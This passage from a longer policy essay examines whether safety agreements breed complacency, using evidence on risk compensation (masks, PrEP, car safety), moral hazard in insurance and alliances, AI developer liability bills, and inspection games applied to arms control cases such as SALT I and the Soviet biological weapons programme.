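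Yan and colleagues could not tell whether transmission rose or fell as a result. That depends on how much masks reduce the risk per minute and whether people wear them during the extra time. As a rough example, suppose someone spends two hours a day indoors with strangers, and a mask order leads him to spend 24 minutes more. His exposure time rises by a fifth, so the mask has to reduce his risk per minute by more than about 17% to leave him safer. But if he spends the extra time eating in a restaurant with his mask off, it doesn't protect him during those 24 minutes.

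Millest, Saeed and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of face-covering use on adherence to other COVID-19 protective behaviours*, reviewed 47 papers and found no consistent evidence for or against risk compensation. They rated nine papers high quality, 33 medium and five low.

The results depended heavily on the method. In 10 of 13 laboratory experiments on physical distancing, people kept less distance when someone else wore a mask, but in five of six field experiments, they kept the same distance or more. One of the laboratory studies may explain the difference, because it also measured how far apart people stood when masks were not an issue. People stood at that normal distance from someone with a mask and further away from someone without one. Comparing only the masked and unmasked conditions would have wrongly suggested that masks make people stand closer than normal.

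Another problem was that 22 of the studies asked people about their own behaviour, and 12 of these asked what they expected or intended to do. Millest and colleagues cite an earlier review in which self-reports overstated how well people followed protective rules by up to five times. If people who wear masks exaggerate more than people who don't, perhaps because they care more about seeming responsible, a survey could miss real risk compensation or even show the opposite.

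### Drugs that prevent HIV

A similar dispute surrounds pre-exposure prophylaxis, or PrEP, a medicine that people without HIV take to avoid catching it. Some doctors and officials worried that users would stop using condoms. Critics had earlier raised similar fears about the contraceptive pill, syphilis treatment and needle exchanges. In *Give PrEP a chance*, Rojas Castro, Delabre and Molina (2019) argue that the field should give up the idea of risk compensation, which they see as tied to moral judgements about sex.

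A review of trials of PrEP, medication taken to prevent HIV, found that it protected every group of users and found no evidence of risk compensation, although participants had also received counselling. A later review of studies with conditions closer to ordinary use found signs of more sex without condoms, perhaps only among men who had already been having it. About half of the 41 participants interviewed in a British trial said they had taken more risks.

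Rojas Castro and colleagues' claim that none of this has undermined PrEP's protection against HIV is well supported, but the evidence they cite on whether behaviour changed is mixed. A change in behaviour matters most for other sexually transmitted infections, which PrEP does not prevent. A user who stops using condoms is, for those infections, like the man with the empty pledge in the simple model. Diagnoses of these infections have increased among PrEP users, partly because they are tested more often.

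The closest medical parallel to false assurance from an agreement also comes from HIV research. Holt and Murphy, whose work Rojas Castro and colleagues describe, suggested that people who do not take PrEP might become less careful because they hear that it exists. They would be relying on a drug that only other people take. They did get some protection from it, since new infections in the community fell as more people took the drug. It is still not known whether feeling safer because of PrEP changes what non-users do.

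To isolate the effect of belief, researchers would need to compare people who think a treatment protects them with people who think it doesn't, while keeping the real protection the same. Rojas Castro and colleagues point out that such a trial would be unethical. Critics of weak agreements therefore lack evidence they would need, because nearly every study of risk compensation concerns a measure that works at least a little.

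### How large the offset is

| Measure | Researchers | Type of evidence | Implied offset share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s car standards | Peltzman, in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* | National figures over time | About 1, including equipment people would have bought anyway |
| 1960s car standards | Crandall and Graham | Figures over time | Above 0, well below 1 |
| 1960s car standards | Garbacz | Peltzman's model, richer data | About 0 |
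| Seat-belt laws | Cohen and Einav | States with laws from different years | No significant sign of any |
| Airbags, antilock brakes | Winston and colleagues | Individual drivers | About 1, inferred from a missing effect |
| Driver assistance | Maheshri and colleagues | Every registered car in Texas | Below 1, otherwise unknown |

A few researchers have reported net harm from safety measures. Vertlib and colleagues mention a study of American seat-belt laws in which deaths rose both inside and outside the car, which would mean drivers offset more than the whole safety gain. Cohen and Einav's result and its replication contradict that finding, and both used laws that took effect at different times across the whole country. On this evidence, drivers usually offset some of a safety gain, sometimes none and perhaps occasionally all of it. The claim that real safety devices make roads more dangerous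 overall has little support.

Hedlund's conditions imply that the offset should be largest for measures that people notice. The results in the table fit this only loosely. Antilock brakes change how a car feels whenever the driver brakes hard, and Winston and colleagues inferred a full offset. A seat belt doesn't change how the car handles, and Cohen and Einav found no clear response. But airbags are less noticeable than antilock brakes, so their offset should have been smaller. Driver assistance is harder to explain, because its warnings are easy to notice, yet the net gain was large. One possible reason is that automatic braking can brake for the driver in an emergency, so it can still help someone who has become careless.

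The response also seems to vary widely between people. Vertlib and colleagues found it only among rule-breakers. They also describe research in which male cyclists rode faster when wearing a helmet but women did not. However, another study that observed cyclists in ordinary traffic found no effect of helmets on speed.

### From drivers to governments

We can learn very little from these studies about how much a government would relax after signing a weak agreement. The most obvious difference is how often people are reminded of the risk. A driver who becomes careless gets a fright at a junction or a traffic ticket. Some PrEP users in an interview study said that the possibility of catching another infection reminded them of the drug's limits. Governments may go decades without a comparable reminder about nuclear accidents or war. The lack of reminders could prolong a false belief, or it could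 keep a pledge from affecting everyday conduct in the first place. Road studies can't show which effect matters more.

A driver also decides alone how fast to go, while a government's precautions depend on legislators, military officers and intelligence agencies. Disagreements among them might block a careless decision, but some of them might use the agreement as an excuse for cuts they already wanted. Studies of drivers have no real counterpart to that.

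A rival government may take advantage if it sees its neighbour become less careful, whereas a wet road doesn't become more slippery when a driver relaxes. An offset that would be modest on the road could therefore do a state much more harm, or none if the rival had no hostile plans.

Researchers would also struggle to measure the effect in national governments, even if it were large. Cohen and Einav had data on dozens of jurisdictions whose residents did not individually choose when a law would begin, and Maheshri and colleagues had data on more than 6,000 types of vehicle. But there are only a few major arms control agreements, and governments choose whether and when to join them.

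The method of looking for the effect does carry over to agreements. Peltzman's critics made progress by checking deaths among people the devices didn't protect, such as pedestrians, because an increase would have been hard to explain without more dangerous driving. The equivalent for an agreement is to check conduct it doesn't cover. If two states sign a pledge about one kind of weapon and then become more reckless with another, while similar states that didn't sign do not, that would be much better evidence than a speech about complacency.

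## Moral hazard: when someone else bears the loss

The man who risks a scratch on his hire car because it is fully insured shows a mild form of moral hazard. Insurance can also encourage fraud. Kuperman's *The Moral Hazard of Humanitarian Intervention* points out that a car owner may even arrange for his car to be stolen if the policy pays more than the car is worth.

According to *The RAND Health Insurance Experiment, Three Decades Later* (Aron-Dine, Einav and Finkelstein, 2013), Kenneth Arrow brought the term "moral hazard" into modern economics in 1963, when he wrote that "medical insurance increases the demand for medical care". Mark Pauly replied in 1968 that this was not a moral failing. When an insurer pays most of the bill, care costs the patient less, so the patient buys more of it. Health economists now mostly use the term for this response to price among people who are equally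 ill.

### Why the insured must keep part of the loss

An insurer could avoid the problem by watching its customers and refusing to pay the careless ones, but it usually can't see how careful they are. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral Hazard and Observability*, analysed contracts for this situation. One party, the agent, chooses how much effort to make, and the other party can't observe the choice. In Holmstrom's model, the agent's satisfaction is

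*U*(*w*) − *V*(*a*)

where *w* is the money he ends up with, *a* is his effort, and *V*(*a*) is how unpleasant he finds that effort. The outcome depends partly on his effort and partly on luck.

Suppose a homeowner has full fire insurance, so that *w* is the same whether or not his house burns down. Checking the wiring then increases *V*(*a*) and gains him nothing, so he doesn't do it. To give him a reason to check, the insurer must leave him worse off after a fire, for example by making him pay the first $5,000 of any loss. But he bought insurance because he dislikes risk, and the $5,000 puts some of that risk back on him. The best contract balances his incentive to check against the risk he has to bear. If he didn't mind risk, the problem would disappear, because he could bear the whole loss himself.

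Holmstrom also worked out when imperfect information about effort improves a contract. The insurer should use any evidence that adds to what the fire shows about the homeowner's care. An electrician's certificate is useful for this reason, even if electricians sometimes make mistakes.

The activity model used earlier can show how much difference the division of losses makes. Suppose the person bears only a fraction *k* of the harm he causes. He will then choose

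*a* = *b* − *k·x*

With *b* = 10 and *x* = 4 as before, the results are:

| Share of harm he bears | Activity | Total harm | Harm to others | His net benefit | Everyone's net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6 | 24 | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| Half | 8 | 32 | 16 | 32 | 16 |
| None | 10 | 40 | 40 | 50 | 10 |

When he bears half the harm, he raises his activity from 6 to 8, and total harm rises from 24 to 32. He is much better off, but other people lose more than he gains.

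Someone who wrongly believed that an empty pledge had halved his risk would also do 8 units and cause a harm of 32, but he would bear all of that harm, and his net benefit would fall to 16. He would return to 6 units if he learned the truth, whereas the insured man already knows the truth and has no reason to cut back. Critics should therefore publicise how weak the pledge is to correct the false belief, but they would have to change who pays for the harm to correct the moral hazard.

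### The RAND Health Insurance Experiment

People who expect to be ill tend to choose generous insurance, so comparing the medical bills of people with different policies can't show how insurance affects spending. The research organisation RAND avoided this selection effect by assigning insurance plans at random. Between 1974 and 1981, it insured more than 5,800 people from about 2,000 households in six parts of the United States.

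Each family kept its plan for three to five years. The four main plans required families to pay 95%, 50%, 25% or none of their medical costs. A fifth charged 25% for most services but 50% for dental and outpatient mental health care, and a sixth charged 95% for outpatient care and nothing for hospital stays. The free plan was the most common, with 32% of families. RAND also capped each family's yearly payments at 5, 10 or 15% of its income, up to a maximum of $1,000 (about $4,000 in 2011 dollars).

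RAND's best-known estimate is that medical spending has a price elasticity of −0.2, meaning people spend about 2% less on care when their share of the cost rises by 10%. Aron-Dine and colleagues caution against relying on this number alone. About a third of the people with a cap reached it each year, after which their care was free for the rest of that year. A patient on the 95% plan who expected to reach the cap by December had little reason to avoid a doctor's bill in June, so it is unclear which price he was responding to. They also point out that the results would be biased if people who expected to be ill were more willing to take part when RAND offered them a generous plan.

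The activity model assumes a much stronger response. In the model, halving the cost to the person raises his activity by a third, while an elasticity of −0.2 implies an increase of only 10 to 15%. Medical care may be unusual, since few people want an operation just because it is cheap.

The experiment is the clearest randomised evidence that people use more of something when they bear less of its cost. But the elasticity measures how the amount of medical care people bought responded to its price. It doesn't show whether insured people smoked more or drove less carefully. The usual worry about safety agreements is that they make people careless before an accident, so the experiment supports the general principle but provides little evidence of how large that effect would be.

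### Guarantees that embolden the protected party

States also provide something like insurance when they promise to protect others. *Mitigating the Moral Hazard of Humanitarian Intervention* (Kuperman, 2007) compares the promise of rescue to a social insurance policy. Kuperman argued in 2008 that such promises can make humanitarian intervention backfire. By his account, governments commit most genocidal violence in retaliation for a rebellion by members of the group they attack. If the group's leaders expect foreign powers to rescue them, rebellion looks less dangerous and more likely to succeed. Some leaders therefore take a risk they would otherwise have avoided, and others deliberately provoke attacks on their own civilians to bring in foreign troops. The help usually arrives too late to protect those civilians.

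This argument combines moral hazard with false assurance. Moral hazard arises when leaders correctly expect to win power with foreign help while villagers suffer the retaliation. If leaders expect the rescue to arrive in time, their assurance is false because they are relying on protection they don't have.

Kuperman presented Bosnia and Kosovo as cases that fit his theory. NATO officials seem to have seen the danger in Kosovo, since the alliance said in 1998 that it didn't want to become the air force of the rebel Kosovo Liberation Army. Kuperman thinks it became the group's air force anyway.

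His statistics support his case less well. He cites one study in which the victims had challenged the state's authority in at least 30 of 44 episodes of mass killing between 1943 and 1988, and another in which at least 11 of 19 genocides were retaliation for a real or perceived threat. But he says the norm of humanitarian intervention emerged after the Cold War, so those groups presumably rebelled without expecting it to protect them. The figures show that rebellion is dangerous, but not that promises of protection cause people to rebel. Kuperman also reports that only 22 of 268 disadvantaged ethnic or communal groups were in violent rebellion in 1995. He accepts that rebellions can happen without hope of rescue, and that interventions have saved thousands of lives.

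The theory also leaves a puzzle, because a prospect of intervention credible enough to encourage rebels should discourage the government from attacking civilians. Kuperman suggests several reasons why it might not. For example, each side may believe what it wants to believe about whether foreign troops will come, or the government may accept the risk of intervention to frighten other groups out of rebelling.

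Another scholar, Western, disputes Kuperman's reading of how often victims provoke the violence. Bílková, in *Some Caution, Please*, objects to applying an idea from insurance to international relations without adapting it, and proposes adding variables such as the probability of genocidal violence. That probability matters because a group that already expects a massacre has much less to lose by rebelling. The danger of a massacre may then explain both the rebellion and the foreign promises.

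In *The Road to Hell*, Kydd and Straus (2013) built a formal model of both deterrence and the encouragement of rebels. They concluded that a stronger commitment to intervene would reduce atrocities overall if the outside power was fairly neutral and decision makers faced other consequences for their actions. Their result shows that moral hazard needn't outweigh the protection, although a model can't establish how neutral real interveners are. Auger, Chang and Sanders (2017) described the literature on the overall effect as "scant".

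Kuperman's main remedy, in an article from the University of Texas's LBJ School, is to avoid interventions that benefit rebels unless the state has targeted civilians. This works like an exclusion in an insurance policy, but it may not stop rebels who are willing to provoke attacks on civilians.

### Alliances that limit their promises

Military alliances create a similar problem. An ally that can count on help may take a harder line in a dispute because its partner will share the losses from any war. Benson (2012), in *Constructing International Security*, argues that states often write their commitments to prevent this. Some promise help only if the adversary takes specific hostile actions, so an ally that starts the fight isn't covered. Others are deliberately vague about whether they would help.

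The first approach requires the defender to know who started the fighting, so Benson argues that the choice of commitment depends partly on how well the defender can observe the hostilities that lead to war. Ambiguity depends less on this knowledge. It means the ally might have to fight alone, which has the same effect as making a homeowner pay for part of his own fire damage.

But vagueness can also fail to deter the adversary. Benson notes that many people blame Britain for failing to deter Germany in July 1914, when its foreign minister, Sir Edward Grey, would neither promise Germany neutrality nor extend guarantees to France and Russia. Emboldening an ally somewhat may also be useful. In *Inducing Deterrence through Moral Hazard in Alliance Contracts*, Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay (2014) agree that allies don't bear all the losses from actions that can lead to war, but they argue that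 moral hazard can produce deterrence. An aggressor may leave a country alone if outside support has made that country more willing to fight back.

### Why most weak agreements create little moral hazard

An alliance changes who bears the losses of a war, but most weak agreements don't shift any losses. When Clinton and Yeltsin promised not to aim missiles at each other, neither offered to compensate or defend the other. An American city would have suffered just as much from a Russian missile after the pledge as before. In the model, *k* stayed the same, so the pledge gave neither government a new reason to take risks at someone else's expense.

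Moral hazard counts against a safety agreement only if the agreement reduces the share of the loss that its signatories bear. Even without an agreement, governments and companies often bear only part of the harm they cause. A nuclear accident can contaminate neighbouring countries, and an AI company whose product causes a disaster can't pay out more than it owns.

An agreement can do this by shifting blame. If a company can escape a lawsuit by showing that it followed a safety standard, its victims bear a loss that the company would otherwise have paid for. Public blame could shift similarly, for example if voters forgive a minister after an accident because the country had signed the relevant treaty. Shifts in public blame are harder to measure, so lawsuits provide better evidence.

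### When compliance is a defence

Suppose that a developer would bear half of the harm from its activity, and a legal defence reduces this to a quarter. In the model, its activity rises from 8 to 9 and total harm from 32 to 36. If the developer must take real precautions to qualify for the defence, total harm could fall below 32, but only if those precautions cut the harm per unit of activity by more than about 12%.

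In American law, compliance with a safety standard has often not been a complete defence. The 1966 act behind the car standards that Peltzman studied provided that meeting a federal standard did not exempt a carmaker from common-law liability. But in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court blocked a lawsuit over a missing airbag because the federal standard had deliberately let carmakers choose between several kinds of protection.

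California legislators considered a much stronger defence for AI developers. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the 2025 version of the bill SB 813 would have let approved private organisations certify AI models. A certified developer would have had a defence against claims for personal injury or property damage, unless it had caused the harm through intentional misconduct. A developer that was careless after certification could have kept the defence, at least until the certifier noticed and withdrew the certificate.

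Legislators dropped that defence before the governor signed the bill on 9 September 2026. *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. A jury can treat a good audit as evidence of care and still find the developer liable, so the developer still has a reason to be careful. Senator McNerney's office described the new framework as voluntary. The state has until 2028 to set the criteria for auditors, so nobody can yet study how the law affects developers.

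An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would shift more of the loss away from AI developers. According to Fortune (2026), frontier AI developers would not be liable for killing or seriously injuring 100 or more people, or for causing more than $1 billion in property damage. This would include cases where AI helped someone make a biological or nuclear weapon. Tolomia (2026) reported in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* that a developer would be protected only if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports.

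The first condition preserves some incentive to take care, because a reckless developer would still have to pay. But it would remove the incentive to avoid ordinary carelessness, where most of the moral hazard would arise. A developer could meet the second condition by publishing a report, even if its precautions were poor. PPC Land noted another exception, which would let a developer skip the required safety protocol for a new model if it didn't reasonably foresee any material difference in capabilities or risks from a model it had already evaluated.

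OpenAI supported the bill. Anthropic opposed it, and one of its officials called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That overstates the protection, which has an exception for recklessness. The shield would also make little difference to the worst disasters, because a company worth $100 billion can't pay for trillions of dollars of damage under any law. It would matter most for disasters that cost more than $1 billion but that the company could still afford.

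A defence based on an audit would be less dangerous if the audit measured care accurately, since a careless developer would fail and lose its protection. Holmstrom recommended using imperfect information in this way. But auditors may not yet be good enough. Business groups opposing another audit bill called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" in a letter quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026). The groups had an interest in saying so, but the committee similarly concluded that there was no robust framework for auditors.

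Legislators can also require audits without offering a shield in return. The committee describes an Illinois bill, SB 315, that requires large developers to hire independent auditors every year and give them all the materials they reasonably need. In describing the bill, the committee mentions no protection from lawsuits for developers that pass the audit. Such audits give outsiders information about how careful a developer is without reducing the developer's share of the loss.

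Federal proposals could raise or lower the share of losses that AI developers bear. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care but also override state AI laws. Its effect on that share depends on how people could enforce the new duty and which state claims they would lose. *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) describes a House Democrat's draft that would increase developers' share by making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue them.

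## Reduced vigilance after arms control agreements

After two governments sign an arms control treaty, each has to decide how closely to watch the other. Critics say the treaty itself lulls them into watching less. According to *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015), Dresher and Kuhn introduced inspection games, which are game-theoretic models of monitoring, in 1962 and 1963 because the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to monitor the agreements they signed.

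### The inspection game

Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996), in *Inspection games in arms control*, describe the aim as finding an inspection scheme that ideally makes the other side obey the treaty. In the simplest version of the game, an inspector decides whether to check on a rival and the rival decides whether to cheat, each without knowing the other's choice. Inspecting lowers the inspector's payoff by *c*, and an undetected violation lowers it by a larger amount, *d*. The rival gains *g* from an undetected violation and loses *f* if caught. An inspector who catches a violation also avoids the loss *d*.

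| | Rival complies | Rival cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector checks | Inspector −*c*, rival 0 | Inspector −*c*, rival −*f* |
| Inspector doesn't check | Inspector 0, rival 0 | Inspector −*d*, rival +*g* |

Neither side can settle on a fixed choice. If the inspector always checked, the rival would always comply and the checks would waste money, but with no checks, the rival would always cheat. In equilibrium, the inspector checks and the rival cheats at random, each at a rate that leaves the other with nothing to gain by changing its behaviour.

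Suppose the rival cheats with probability *v*. If the inspector doesn't check, he loses *v·d* on average, and if he does, he loses *c*. These are equal when

*v* = *c*/*d*

Now suppose the inspector checks with probability *p*. Cheating earns the rival (1 − *p*)*g* − *p·f* on average, and complying earns it nothing. These are equal when

*p* = *g*/(*g* + *f*)

With *c* = 1, *d* = 10, *g* = 4 and *f* = 16, the rival cheats 10% of the time and the inspector checks 20% of the time. The inspector's average loss is 1.

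An inspector who understands the game won't relax just because his rival has signed an agreement. He knows that if he checked less than a fifth of the time, the rival would gain by cheating and would cheat at every opportunity.

The inspector may still have a good reason to check less. Suppose the treaty adds a penalty that raises *f* from 16 to 36. The inspector then needs to check only 10% of the time, because a smaller chance of detection is enough to deter the rival. The rival still cheats 10% of the time, and the inspector's average loss is still 1. So a cut in a government's monitoring after a treaty doesn't by itself prove that the treaty made the government complacent.

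### How a treaty could still weaken monitoring

In this model, an inspector can be lulled if he underestimates how often his rival cheats. Suppose the treaty persuades him that the rival now cheats only 5% of the time, when the true figure is still 10%. He expects to lose 0.5 by not checking and 1 by checking, so he stops. If the rival doesn't notice, it carries on as before and his average loss is still 1, so his mistake does no harm. If the rival does notice, it will cheat every time, and he will lose 10.

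A treaty can also lead to more cheating without misleading anyone, if it makes inspections more burdensome or accusations more damaging to the inspector. If *c* doubles to 2, the rival cheats 20% of the time. The same happens if *c* stays at 1 but the inspector loses another 5 whenever he catches his rival, perhaps because the accusation wrecks talks on the next treaty. He then gains 5 instead of 10 from catching a violation, so the rival can cheat twice as often before inspecting becomes worthwhile.

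Some treaties make inspection cheaper instead. The 1972 SALT I agreements, which limited American and Soviet nuclear missiles and missile defences, barred each country from interfering with the satellites the other used to check compliance. If such a rule halves *c*, the violation rate falls to 5%.

*Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) analyses a longer game in which the inspector has a limited number of inspections to spread over time. If he can commit in advance to how often he will inspect, the other side obeys as long as inspections remain. In the simple game, an inspector who could credibly promise to check slightly more than 20% of the time would face no cheating, and his average loss would fall from 1 to about 0.2. A weak agreement doesn't offer this benefit because it has no inspections to commit to.

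Research on people who supervise machines gives some reason to think that monitors can develop mistaken beliefs. In a 1993 experiment, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers fly a simulator by hand while an automatic system monitored the engines. The volunteers missed far more of the system's failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied. Psychologists call this automation complacency. An analyst who has found no violations for ten years might similarly begin to skim satellite photographs.

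But the volunteers became complacent only when they had other tasks to do. They monitored the system well when that was their only task. An intelligence agency can assign people to do nothing but look for violations, and some of them will hope to advance their careers by finding one.

### What happens after a government detects a violation

In the inspection game, the rival automatically incurs the penalty *f* when the inspector catches it. The strategist Fred Iklé pointed out in *After Detection* (1961) that somebody has to choose to impose that penalty. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question* (Roberts, 2001) quotes his warning that a state won't be deterred if it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

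Iklé examined several possible reactions to a violation, which he had already set out in a RAND memorandum, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960). He expected little from world opinion because people forget quickly. He thought economic and political sanctions would deter cautious states more than adventurous ones, and that the injured government might drop the sanctions to protect policies that mattered more to it.

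The injured government could also rebuild the forces it would have had without the treaty. But a cheater who was caught would then be no worse off than without the treaty, and one who was not caught would gain an advantage. Iklé described the cheater's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". To deter cheating, the injured government therefore had to threaten to go further, by spending more on defence and risking a faster arms race, but Iklé doubted that it would.

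Democracies have particular trouble with this because they need public support for such sacrifices. Iklé said that the public had to see the evidence of a violation as authoritative and impartial. Roberts gives an example of what happens when it doesn't. The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its proxies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, but failed to convince many of its allies, who concluded that they couldn't trust American evidence.

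To add Iklé's argument to the game, suppose the inspector punishes only a fraction *q* of the violations he finds, and an unpunished violation does as much damage as an unseen one. The rival now faces punishment with probability *p·q* instead of *p*, and catching a violation saves the inspector *q·d* on average instead of *d*. The equilibrium becomes *v* = *c*/(*q·d*) and *p* = *g*/(*q*(*g* + *f*)).

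| Share of detected violations he punishes | How often he checks | How often the rival cheats |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20% | 10% |
| Half | 40% | 20% |
| A quarter | 80% | 40% |

If the inspector punishes fewer than a fifth of the violations he finds, the rival gains by cheating even if the inspector checks every time. In this model, missing half of all violations weakens deterrence as much as ignoring half of those found. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes a more general version that allows for both missed violations and false alarms.

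In *Challenging the Arms Control Mythology* (2026), a symposium published by the National Institute for Public Policy, the former White House official Susan Koch described four cases in which a state broke its disarmament obligations. Only the Soviet case ended well. After years of denial, the Soviet Union admitted that its radar at Krasnoyarsk violated the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, and dismantled enough of the radar that it could no longer work. Only war resolved the German violations after 1919 and the Iraqi violations after 1991, and North Korea's violations continue. In three of the four cases, the violator generally cared more about breaking the rules than others cared about enforcing them.

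These cases support Iklé's pessimism, but Koch chose them because a state had broken the rules, so they don't show how often treaties fail. They also aren't examples of lulling in the strict sense, because a government that sees a violation and decides not to respond may be well informed. The treaty caused the inaction only if the government would have responded more firmly to the same weapons if it had never signed, for example because it would have had no treaty to protect.

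### The 1963 test ban

A treaty can also have a stimulating effect, leading to more arms spending or monitoring. Sean Lynn-Jones looked for both effects in a 1987 study of superpower arms control and found little evidence that agreements had generally lulled the United States. Looking for both is important because a government might relax in one area and work harder in another, and total defence spending would not show the difference.

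The clearest stimulating effect followed the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the Senate that the chiefs' most serious reservations concerned the "fear of a euphoria in the West which will eventually reduce our vigilance". They recommended four safeguards, and the Senate insisted on them:

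- an ambitious programme of underground tests;
- well-funded nuclear weapons laboratories;
- readiness to resume testing in the atmosphere at short notice;
- better equipment for detecting violations.

In his Arms Control Wonk essay *Lulling and Stifling*, Krepon said these safeguards resulted in more than 700 underground tests. That is about 24 a year until the last one in 1992. The safeguards probably didn't cause all of them, since the treaty allowed underground testing and the military would have wanted some anyway. But the promise to test made it harder for later presidents to stop, and the requirement for better detection equipment called for more vigilance.

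The officials who promoted the treaty also used it to argue for more weapons. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) describes how the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told the Senate that the ban could increase American nuclear superiority because the United States was better at testing underground. In private, he told the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, that both countries should "continue to expand their forces". The United States also agreed to keep a large force in West Germany more or less permanently.

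The test ban is therefore strong evidence against the claim that treaties always make governments less vigilant. The public may have reacted differently, since protests against nuclear testing declined after 1963, but that decline is better evidence about crowding out than about military vigilance.

Taylor's fear may have been justified. The chiefs asked for safeguards because they expected the country to relax, and the safeguards may be the reason it didn't. Krepon counts warnings like Taylor's among the false alarms about arms control, but a warning that leads people to take precautions will often look like a false alarm afterwards. The test ban shows only that a government can prevent lulling if its critics are strong enough to demand safeguards as a condition of ratification. Critics have much less opportunity to make such demands when an agreement needs no ratification.

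### American defence after SALT I

SALT I is a harder case, because American defence spending did fall afterwards. The 1972 agreements froze the number of long-range missile launchers and banned nationwide missile defences. American military spending fell from roughly 9% of GDP in 1968 to 6.5% in 1972 and 5% in 1976.

But by that measure, spending fell faster in the four years before SALT I than in the four years after it. The United States was withdrawing from Vietnam for most of this period, and the public was tired of the war. The treaty may have contributed to the later fall, but these figures don't show that it did. If the treaty had made the country less vigilant, the decline should have sped up.

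The nuclear programmes show even less sign of reduced vigilance. SALT I limited launchers but not warheads, and the United States kept fitting several warheads to each missile. Nixon's defence secretary, Melvin Laird, told Congress that he could support the agreements only if it also funded new weapons, including the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber. Cameron writes that successive administrations expanded and then modernised their nuclear forces, partly to win over sceptical hawks at home and partly to reassure allies. *The Purposes of Arms Control* argues that governments often negotiate to gain a military advantage as well as to reduce danger. Officials who negotiate for advantage are unlikely to think that signing a treaty ends the competition.

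US missile defence is the best candidate for a case in which an arms control agreement reduced vigilance. The ABM Treaty allowed a limited defence, and the Soviet Union kept one around Moscow, but the United States closed its only site in 1976. But doubts about missile defence predated the treaty. In 1969, opponents came within one vote of stopping the US programme in the Senate, largely because they doubted that it would work.

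*Changes in Public Support for U.S. Military Spending* (1980) used national survey data to show that the share of Americans who wanted higher military spending rose from 12% in 1973 to 30% in 1978, the opposite of what the lulling charge predicts. It attributed the rise to the fading influence of Vietnam, the growth of some conservative beliefs and stronger feeling against the Soviet Union and communism. The data begin a year after SALT I, so they can't rule out a brief lull in 1972.

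The public was much more suspicious of the next treaty, SALT II. *The politics of arms control and the strategic balance* (Platt, 1982) tries to explain why the treaty acquired such a poor reputation under President Carter and why the Senate never ratified it. If SALT I had made Americans complacent about Soviet missiles, SALT II should have met less opposition.

Michaela Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, an occasional paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, emphasises that the Soviet Union dramatically increased the number and lethality of its strategic warheads after the 1972 agreements, contrary to American expectations. This is a serious criticism of SALT I, and it shows that some Americans overestimated what the agreements would achieve. But it doesn't show that the United States let down its guard, because the country was adding warheads too.

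Some of the danger in this period may have come from the stimulating effect instead. The economist Thomas Schelling complained in 1985 that arms control had lost its way since 1972, because negotiators argued about numbers while both sides built faster and more accurate missiles. Such missiles make it easier, at least in theory, to destroy an enemy's weapons in a first strike. Cameron argues that the American improvements that reassured hawks and allies introduced this kind of instability. If Cameron is right, critics could argue that SALT I increased risk because governments built new weapons to show they hadn't relaxed, rather than because they had relaxed.

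### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, is the strongest case for the claim that arms control agreements make states less vigilant. It bans the development and possession of biological weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military facility in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The United States raised the matter with Moscow in March 1980, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

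The treaty protected its members much less than it appeared to, and a major power broke it for about two decades. The case against the treaty also depends on showing that Western governments watched less closely, or prepared less well, because of it, which is harder to establish.

The largest cut in the American biological weapons effort came before the Biological Weapons Convention. President Nixon ended the offensive programme in November 1969, more than two years before the convention opened for signature. His advisers thought the weapons had little military value for a country with nuclear weapons, and the decision didn't depend on the Soviet Union doing the same. The end of the offensive programme should therefore not be counted as an effect of the convention.

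The treaty might still have made the earlier decision to end the programme harder to reverse. Without it, suspicion of the Soviet Union in the late 1970s might have led the United States to restart the programme or to spend more on vaccines and detection. The treaty prohibited a new offensive programme but allowed defensive work, so critics would need to show that officials wanted to do more and that their colleagues cited the treaty as a reason not to.

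Intelligence agencies could also have missed the programme because biological weapons work is hard to detect, rather than because they were complacent. A large missile silo is visible from space, but a weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine factory. Roberts notes that the line between prohibited and permitted activity is especially unclear in biology, because the treaty allows defensive research. In the inspection game, this means a high *c* and many missed violations, so even a fully informed inspector would face a lot of cheating. The agencies would have had the same trouble seeing inside Soviet laboratories without a treaty.

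The US response to the Sverdlovsk accident is some evidence that Americans were still watching. The US government confronted Moscow but could not prove its case, and some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation of contaminated meat plausible. They may have given Moscow the benefit of the doubt because it had signed the convention, or because contaminated meat can cause anthrax and they had no access to the city.

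Iklé's argument fits the later events better than the lulling argument does. After Pasechnik defected, Britain and the United States had good evidence of a huge violation. They pressed Mikhail Gorbachev about it in private instead of accusing him in public, while they also wanted his cooperation on German reunification and cuts in nuclear and conventional forces. Iklé predicted this kind of trade-off, in which the injured party protects policies that seem more important than punishing a violation. Private pressure may have been the better choice, since a public accusation could have weakened Gorbachev without ending the programme. The United States, Britain and Russia later set up a joint process to bring Russia into full compliance.

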